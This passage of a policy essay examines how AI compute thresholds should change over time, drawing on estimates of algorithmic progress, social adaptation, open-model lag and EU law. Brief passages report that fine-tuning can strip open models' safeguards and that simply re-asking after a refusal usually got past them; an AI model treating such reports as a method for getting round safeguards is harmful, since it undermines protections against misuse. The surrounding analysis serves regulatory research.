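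Ho and a different group of colleagues tried a broader measure of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Developers quickly reach the top scores on any single benchmark, so the group combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is the capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing the method, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The group's averages were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the compute needed fell about sixfold a year.

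The result is very sensitive to k, and the group had enough data to estimate k for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations imply yearly falls of fivefold and fourfold, but the third implies twentyfold. The group suspected that the third figure was wrong but had no strong reason to drop it, and gave an overall range of 1 to 50. It also left out distilled models, because their totals would not include the compute used for the teacher model.

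Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, made the highest of the main estimates in December 2025. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each score fell. His figures include the effects of post-training and distillation. Epoch AI lists his median rate as 16-fold a year and his own overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An average that gives more weight to the score levels with better data is about 60-fold.

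One pair of models suggests the rate might be this high. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with about an eleventh of the training compute, which works out to more than a fortyfold improvement a year. But the newer model reasons at length and wrote several times as much text to answer the same questions, so part of its gain came from inference compute.

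Critics of Scher's method raised this point, and also argued that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. They distrusted the method because its rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score level. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and about a week later Anthropic released a model at the same level that had probably needed far less compute, a drop too large to come from a week of better algorithms. Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, and the median stayed at 16-fold while the average fell to 44-fold. One critic still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress but agreed that threefold was too low. For one score level, this critic forecast a 13-fold fall over the following year, while Scher forecast a 20-fold fall.

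Whether an index should include distillation depends on the rule. If a law only requires reports, large companies keep training stronger models, and smaller developers can learn from their output. A regulator who ignores distillation would miss much of this catch-up. Under a worldwide ban on large training runs, developers could distill only from existing models. Distillation would let them reproduce those models' abilities with little compute but not go beyond them, so a rate that includes it would overstate how quickly developers could reach new capabilities without exceeding the ban's compute limit.

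Ho's best guess for all kinds of training together is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his guess might change from one day to the next. He finds some support for a rate of several times a year in a comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on a test of general knowledge, and from this he infers a rate of two- to fivefold a year.

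### A 10^26 threshold after three years

The table shows how far a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall if a law lowered it by the index formula for three years. Each new threshold is 10^26 divided by the cube of the yearly rate, a calculation that does not come from any of the studies. The cost of a run at the threshold is based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and assumes that the price of compute does not change.

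| Yearly rate | Basis for the rate | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $320,000 |
| 16-fold | Scher's median | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | $320 |

At the threefold rate, the law would still exempt a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At 16-fold, the threshold would be below the Commission's 10^23 FLOP line for general-purpose models. At 60-fold, a single A100 chip could exceed it in two and a half weeks.

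A 60-fold annual rate implies that $320 will buy the abilities of a $70 million model after three years, which is hard to believe. The rate may describe how quickly developers caught up with a few inefficient models, but nobody has shown that they can repeat it every year from an efficient starting point. Any error in the rate also compounds. Estimates based on threefold and 60-fold rates differ 20-fold after one year and 8,000-fold after three.

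### Gains that depend on the size of the run

The index formula assumes that a better algorithm cuts compute by the same factor in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models and adding or removing one innovation at a time. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the innovations' combined gain was 7.9-fold. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total stayed below 100-fold.

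Gundlach and colleagues then looked for gains that grow with the size of the run. They compared the transformer with an earlier standard architecture for language, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated these results to the compute levels of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gap. The "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers expand a model and its training data in equal proportion, also gave a gain that grows with scale, about 3.7-fold at 2023 levels.

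The two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Those gains totaled 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from developers getting more out of these two changes as they trained larger models.

Gundlach and colleagues tested only models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. They also didn't test changes in the training data or innovations after 2023.

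If the finding holds, the historical rate is a poor guide to a threshold that lawmakers set in 2023 or later. Developers were already using transformers and the Chinchilla rule by then, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP already reflected those gains. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. As developers train larger versions, such a model seems to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, so the yearly improvement is zero. An index would have to measure progress from the methods in use when the law took effect.

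A low threshold should also fall more slowly than a high one if new methods help small runs less. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed ninefold at 10^26 FLOP but only threefold at 10^24. To hold capability constant, a regulator would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 and a threshold of 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23. Applying the ninefold figure to both would make the lower threshold three times as strict as it should be. A single threshold should likewise fall by a smaller factor each time, because the effect of each new method has to be measured at the size the threshold has already reached.

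Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means for a cap on training runs, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. At that slower rate, about 1.9-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 1.5 × 10^25 after three years, four times as high as it would be at the threefold rate. Forethought concludes that a fixed cap on training runs would work better than people had thought, which weakens the case in MIRI's draft treaty for restricting research.

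### Whether small runs can keep improving

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, draw a less reassuring conclusion from a similar distinction. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large runs and compute-independent if it helps about equally in runs of any size. From published results, they estimate that the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, cut the compute needed 20- to 50-fold, and that layer normalisation, a compute-independent method of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range, cut it about 1.7-fold. Because compute-independent gains exist, they argue that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it.

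Their experiments support the distinction only weakly. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. Two techniques that they classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one close to the baseline. That fits the idea that these techniques need scale, but the team didn't test a model large enough for them to help. Two models that differ in size by a factor of about two can't establish how gains behave across the thousandfold differences that matter for regulation.

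Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), estimating that compute-dependent innovations produced perhaps 99% of historical gains. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, doubts that compute limits innovation that much. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and notes that progress has not slowed even though only a few laboratories can run experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips.

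Davidson and Josephson disagree mainly about how much compute people need to discover an innovation, but an index depends on how much the innovation helps a run just below the threshold. The transformer shows the difference, because its inventors needed little compute, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the design helps a large run far more than a small one.

A cap could also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large runs but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If a law limited compute, they would have a reason to look for methods that work in small runs, and the slow past progress at small scale would be a poor guide to future progress.

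Recent data suggest that progress among small models can be fast. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but better methods mattered much more among smaller models. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Even spread over the full two and a half years of data, those falls come to about 5-fold and 36-fold a year.

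Mertens and colleagues also estimate that the progress shared by all developers amounted to only a 7.5-fold gain over the period. The much larger falls come from particular companies and models that did far better than average. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient at turning compute into test performance as models at the 10th. An index based on shared progress would miss the most efficient small models, while one based on the best model at each score would cover them but be too strict for everyone else.

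Better training data may explain why small models improved so quickly on benchmarks even though Gundlach and colleagues found small gains from new architectures. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han, combined seven model designs with seven training datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements came to about 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below the usual threefold estimate. Their runs may have been too small to show gains that depend on scale, they used easy tests, and they left out synthetic data.

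They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Better architectures may therefore help most in big runs, and data filtering in small ones. A threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP would move from big runs to small ones, and nobody has measured the combined effect of architectures and filtering across that range.

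### Whether a law could use one of these rates

Lawmakers could not responsibly write any of the published rates into a statute as a permanent yearly divisor. Several of the intervals run from about 2 to 50 or more, and the studies disagree about whether to count post-training, distillation and better data. Threefold, sixfold and tenfold rates all fall within the intervals of Ho and Besiroglu's team, the Rosetta Stone team and Scher. A regulator might defend threefold for a year or so as a cautious rate for a reporting rule, but a ban needs a better-supported figure because errors would do more harm.

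The right rate also depends on which capability the threshold is meant to mark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the near-best score achieved at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier generations still described later models well, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising. A threshold aimed at mathematical ability would therefore have to fall, while one aimed at some other skills could stay where it was, unless those tests looked stable only because they had become too easy. Mertens and colleagues also found faster shared progress in mathematics, 11-fold over their period compared with 7.5-fold on the broader test.

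None of these studies measures how much compute it takes to reach a dangerous ability. A regulator could narrow the range most by measuring that directly. A laboratory would train models of several sizes with the methods of the year the law took effect and with current methods, giving each model the same post-training effort and inference budget. It would then compare how much compute the older and current methods needed to reach the same result on tests related to the danger. Harmless tests could replace the most sensitive ones if the laboratory had shown that scores on the two rise together.

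The computing cost would be modest for a government. At Heim and Koessler's price, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000, so a grid of 49 runs like Patel and Han's would cost about $3.4 million. Each run would be four orders of magnitude larger than their largest. Staff, repeated runs and the search for good training settings would add a great deal to the cost. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to 10^26 FLOP, but over three orders of magnitude instead of seven.

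Experiments with public methods would miss what companies keep secret, so regulators would also need better data on real models. Ho cites the lack of public figures on post-training compute as a main reason nobody can reliably estimate progress in post-training. Developers could report their post-training compute, along with the compute behind any stronger model whose output they used. Catch-up progress shows up in smaller models, so the regulator would also have to ask a sample of developers below the threshold for the same figures.

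## Whether the same capability stays equally dangerous

A regulator can use the rate of algorithmic improvement to work out how much less compute developers need each year to reach a given capability, but not whether that capability remains as dangerous. A model that finds software flaws is a serious threat while most systems contain unpatched flaws, and a smaller one after their owners have fixed them. If the danger shrinks, a threshold that falls as fast as algorithms improve will eventually cover models that no longer pose much danger.

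### Efficiency gains as an upper limit

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains "merely define the upper limit" on how quickly regulators may need to lower a threshold. The danger also depends on attackers, defences and institutions, which change over time. If defenders gain more than attackers, or institutions learn to manage the risks, regulators could lower the threshold more slowly, leave it unchanged or even raise it. Heim and Koessler criticise the AI Act's guidance on updating its threshold because it mentions only technical developments.

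They give no formula for this, so the one below is only a simple way to write their argument down. As before, g is the yearly efficiency factor. Let a be the adaptation factor, the yearly increase in the capability that society can withstand, measured in effective compute. If a = 2, a model needs twice as much effective compute after one year to do the same harm. Each year the threshold changes by a factor of a/g, so after t years it is

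T(t) = T0 × (a/g)^t

When a is 1, this is the earlier index formula. The table uses g = 3 and a threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP.

| Adaptation factor | Yearly change in the threshold | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (society does not adapt) | Falls to a third | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| a = 3 (adaptation matches efficiency gains) | None | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| a = 4 (adaptation is faster) | Rises by a third | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

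Efficiency gains set an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall only if a is at least 1. Heim and Koessler note that malicious actors may become more numerous or more capable, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. If society became more vulnerable and a fell to 0.5, the threshold would have to fall sixfold a year, compared with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms.

Errors in a and g both compound over time. A regulator who assumes a = 3 when the true value is 1 will leave the threshold at 10^25. After two years, a developer could stay below it and still train a model with nearly nine times the effective compute at which the danger begins. Assuming a = 1 when the true value is 3 would make the threshold nine times too low after two years.

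Society also adapts to some dangers faster than to others. Suppose that models now become dangerous for hacking at 10^25 FLOP and for biological weapons at 10^26, that a is 4 for hacking and 1 for biology, and that g is 3. After two years, models would become dangerous for hacking at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and for biological weapons at 1.1 × 10^25. A single threshold meant to cover both would then have to fall threefold a year to keep up with the biological danger, however well companies defend their software.

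### Marginal risk

Critics of restrictions on open models often compare a new model with what people can already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk: the extra risk that an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat and the people who would carry it out.
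2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though their conclusions could still be correct. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in 2024 for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many of these models run on a laptop.

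One objection to lowering a threshold is that the models it newly covers may add little marginal risk. Suppose a company publishes an open model, and a year later a startup can train an equally capable one with a third of the compute. Cutting the threshold to a third would cover the startup's model, but anyone who wants to misuse that capability can download the older model, so restricting the new one may prevent very little harm. Uren (2026) makes a similar argument about closed models in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, and Uren thought open models were catching up so quickly that the restriction mattered little.

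A capability can have low marginal risk because society has adapted to it, so it does less harm, or because an equally capable model is already public. In the second case, the capability may be as harmful as before, but restricting one more copy of it doesn't help. A regulator who finds that new models add little risk therefore can't determine the adaptation factor from that finding alone.

### How soon open models catch up

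The objection is stronger the sooner open models reach a given level. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese developers and others cut off from the best chips would be two to three years behind the frontier if better algorithms remained widely available. But several of the leading open models of 2026 come from Chinese companies and are only months behind.

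Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model's central score must be higher than the older leading model's, the lag grows to six months.

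Even six months may be too short an estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones indicate.

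In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put open models' lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

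AISI warned that this might not hold for two closed models' jump in hacking ability in April 2026. Later results suggest the gap remains large on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models at developing working attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on its own hacking index at six to seven months.

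Some of these open models were trained with less compute than the European threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its index score is slightly above that of xAI's Grok 4, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, both released in December 2025, each took a little over 4 × 10^24. If the Commission had lowered its threshold threefold before these releases, all three models would have exceeded it. Lowering it now would cover new models of the same ability, but the weights of the earlier models would stay in circulation.

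### What an earlier release leaves undecided

The objection applies only if someone has already published an open model at the dangerous level. Supporters of a falling threshold can reply that regulators who lowered it in time could have examined that model, or prevented it under a ban, before anyone copied the weights. This reply works best for an international agreement, because a single country can't stop foreign developers from publishing. A domestic rule will therefore more often restrict models whose equivalents its residents can already download.

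A rule based only on marginal risk also lets the baseline rise with each release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases can add up to a large one even if every release looks acceptable on its own. For example, if a regulator allows any model with up to 25% more effective compute than the best open model so far, ten releases that each use the full allowance raise the permitted level to more than nine times where it began. The warning carries some weight with open developers because Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

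A capability that is already public can also become more dangerous as it gets cheaper or easier to use. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. More attempts matter when success is rare. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a thousand attempts will probably all fail, but a hundred thousand will succeed about ten times. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, which gives more people access to the same capability.

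Tse and colleagues explain that a skilled team can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people without those skills can then run. A few harmful training examples may be enough to undo safety training. The framework therefore measures an open model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after modification, and treats a lower level of capability as dangerous than it would in a closed model.

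Companies can monitor and ban users of their closed models, so an open model of equal ability may still add risk. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that closed release is safe, because people get around those safeguards too. But AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, asking again usually worked.

None of these replies proves that every model at an old capability level will always need the same duties. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds little risk if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, and they recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier. They add that the same capability can be above or below the danger level "depending on the resilience of the receiving society at the time of release". Open models can raise that resilience, because defenders can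 adapt them and run them on their own machines. For Tse and colleagues, the risk depends on whether defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers.

### Cyber defence in 2026

Software security offers the best recent evidence of adaptation, because many companies used AI to look for flaws before attackers had equally capable models. Anthropic says that in February 2026 its model Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them highly severe, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. After Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

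Other organisations also found more flaws. In June, major software organisations published about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the highest monthly number before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws. Disclosures also don't measure safety directly, because users become safer only after they install a fix.

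The fixes came much more slowly. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports figures that Anthropic published on May 22. By then the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. That was only weeks after the programme began, so the share may have risen since. But volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and four to seven months is a short time for them to work through hundreds of reports.

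A fix can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. This used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic reports that frontier models can now do much of it, which makes people who have not yet updated more vulnerable. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Its developer, Z.ai, had known the model was good at hacking, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

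So the adaptation factor probably differs by target. A browser company with a large security team and automatic updates may become safer against a given model within months. A hospital with old equipment may not, and could become more vulnerable as attacks get cheaper. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a disagreement over this. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a real breach. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about the targets they have in mind, but a threshold has to protect slow-adapting targets like hospitals as well.

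### What biology trials can show

In biology, researchers have mostly studied how dangerous a given capability is in the first place. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet alone. They add that a lack of information may not be the main obstacle. Models have since become much better at answering biology questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and at troubleshooting experiments. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that a novice with the model can do the laboratory work.

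Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial reported in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

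So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested novices, and people with some training might gain more from the same help. By mid-2026 the models were a year old, and open models had caught up with them in general ability. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly above OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 on Epoch AI's index. The result is mainly evidence about capabilities that are already public. It gives some reason not to treat those capabilities as catastrophic for biology, but it does not show that the more capable models a regulator has yet to decide on would be safe.

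The trial also can't show adaptation, because it measured one capability at one time. A regulator could test for adaptation by repeating the trial with the same models after society's defences had changed. For example, a new rule might require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check every order for dangerous sequences, which Tse and colleagues list among the measures that make a society more resilient. If the rule stopped people who could otherwise have finished the work, the same model would have become less dangerous.

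### Measuring adaptation

Regulators could do something similar for hacking by keeping several open models of different ability unchanged after release and testing them each year against copies of ordinary networks, such as those of hospitals and small firms. The copies would install updates as late as real organisations do. Suppose that in the first year a model with an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP breaks into half of the hospital networks, and a year later only a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can do so. For hospitals, a is then 2. If g is 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall by a third, to 6.7 × 10^24, instead of by two thirds.

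Existing tests don't measure whether the same capability stays equally dangerous. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and attackers pay no penalty for setting off alerts. Those tests can compare one model with another, but the results would stay the same even if every real hospital improved its security. The models in a yearly test would also need the best current software tools and fine-tuning, since real attackers would use them. Otherwise regulators would mistake poor results from an outdated setup for a sign of better defences.

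Until regulators have measurements like these, they have to assume a value for a. Kapoor and colleagues rated the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low because they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. In 2026 defenders did get the best tools first, but many had not yet installed the resulting fixes. Because published weights can't be recalled, this delay is a reason for regulators to assume a = 1 in rules on publishing weights unless someone shows otherwise, and to consider a lower value where attacks are getting cheaper faster than defences improve. They can use a more optimistic value for a reporting rule, because they can correct the threshold the following year if they are wrong, although any weights published in the meantime will stay public.

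## Who moves the threshold, by what rule, and how thresholds have moved so far

Estimates of algorithmic progress and social adaptation affect a threshold only when someone with legal power acts on them. Legislators can change the threshold themselves, let a regulator change it, or write a rule that changes it automatically. Heim and Koessler distinguish fixed values, which regulators update, from dynamic values, which change by a stated rule, and note that the EU and the United States both chose fixed values. Regulators can update a fixed value by judgement or by testing models. A dynamic value can depend on a formula or on the models that other developers train.

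### Four ways to move the number

A regulator who sets the threshold by judgement can weigh efficiency gains, better defences and the number of firms that would have to comply. But nothing forces the regulator to act, and if officials delay, better algorithms let developers train more capable models below the threshold without anyone having to defend this loosening. Judgement also invites lobbying, which is why the open developers who opposed SB 1047 were so worried about the agency's discretion.

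A formula removes the discretion, since a statute could set a schedule of falling thresholds in advance. A volunteer project could then plan around it. But legislators would have to fix the rate before anyone had measured it. If they chose threefold a year and the true rate was twofold, the threshold would be 2.25 times too low after two years and 7.6 times too low after five. They could limit the error by making the schedule lapse after two years unless the regulator confirmed the rate with new measurements.

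A threshold tied to the largest training run rises as the leading companies scale up. Legislators could tie it to the best open model instead, so that duties apply only to models more capable than any that people can already download. This would turn the marginal-risk argument into an automatic rule. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the leaders' effective compute grows twelvefold. If open models are six months behind, the best one has about 1/3.5 of the leading model's effective compute. With the largest run at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It would rise with each stronger open release, and the capability it marked could never fall, because nobody can withdraw published weights. A single developer's release would also loosen the rules for every closed model of the same ability.

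A regulator can recalibrate the threshold by testing models, without forecasting algorithmic progress. Suppose legislators choose a 2026 model trained with 10^25 FLOP as the reference. Each year the regulator looks for training runs that match it on the same tests, and if developers now need only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that becomes the threshold. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would work roughly like this. The result depends heavily on which developers the regulator looks at. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varies widely even among models from the same company, so a threshold based on the most efficient run could be many times lower than one based on a typical run. Including distilled models would lower it further.

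These methods could also be combined, with a formula moving the threshold between tests and each new test correcting the formula. Heim and Koessler likewise want regulators to keep the power to change a dynamic threshold as they learn more about the risks.

### What Article 51(3) requires

In the EU, *Article 51(3)* requires the Commission to change the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. It makes changes through delegated acts, which amend details of a law without reopening the whole of it.

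The paragraph can support lowering the number, because it lists algorithmic improvements first among the developments that might justify a change. It can also support raising it, because the state of the art normally means the best models at the time, which have generally used more compute each year.

Heim and Koessler favour the second reading because Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, without giving a date. They argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models of a particular year, they would have named the year for the sake of legal certainty. On this reading, the compute threshold has to move with the frontier.

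On that reading, most algorithmic progress gives no reason to lower the threshold. Suppose one year's best model takes 10^26 FLOP, and the next year's takes 4 × 10^26 with methods that are three times as efficient. Matching the new leader with the new methods takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold should rise fourfold, regardless of the efficiency gain. Better algorithms justify a cut only when the leading models need less compute. If the new leader had needed only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold should have fallen by half. Something like this may have happened when OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so the Act's mention of algorithmic improvement makes sense on either reading.

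The two readings give very different thresholds for December 2026. Lawmakers settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If the aim is to keep the threshold at the capability that much compute produced then, three years of threefold annual progress lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If the aim is to stay within a factor of ten of the largest run, Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or higher. The second figure is 135 times the first, and the Commission could defend either as reflecting the state of the art.

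Officials have leaned towards updating thresholds so that they keep singling out the most advanced models, which is the purpose given in the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Q&A also mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models, a factor Article 51(3) omits, and that additional thresholds could be introduced, which would let the Commission raise one threshold and lower another.

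The Commission can also designate a dangerous model individually if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, without changing the threshold. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data and compute, which officials may estimate from cost, time or energy use. In preliminary guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Individual designation does not affect harmless models of the same size, but open developers can't calculate beforehand whether their models will be designated.

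Under Article 97, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission must also consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can withdraw the Commission's power altogether. Withdrawal would not affect acts already in force, so a badly chosen threshold could stay in place after the Commission had lost the power to correct it quickly.

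### Requests for a higher number in Europe

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold and its accompanying criteria by 2 August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about AI risks, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments on 18 September.

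The Commission did raise a different threshold that summer, the one for counting as a general-purpose model, from 10^22 FLOP in its draft guidelines to 10^23 in the final version, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Officials can tighten or loosen a threshold without changing the number by changing which compute counts towards it. Technology's Legal Edge reports that developers of distilled or compressed versions of models above 10^23 FLOP have to take the original model's compute into account. If that also applied at 10^25, a small model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the output of a 10^26 teacher would exceed the threshold. The version of the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, that New York legislators passed in 2025 used a separate clause to cover models distilled from a covered model if the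 compute cost more than $5 million. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, would loosen the European rule for models that developers improve mostly through reinforcement learning.

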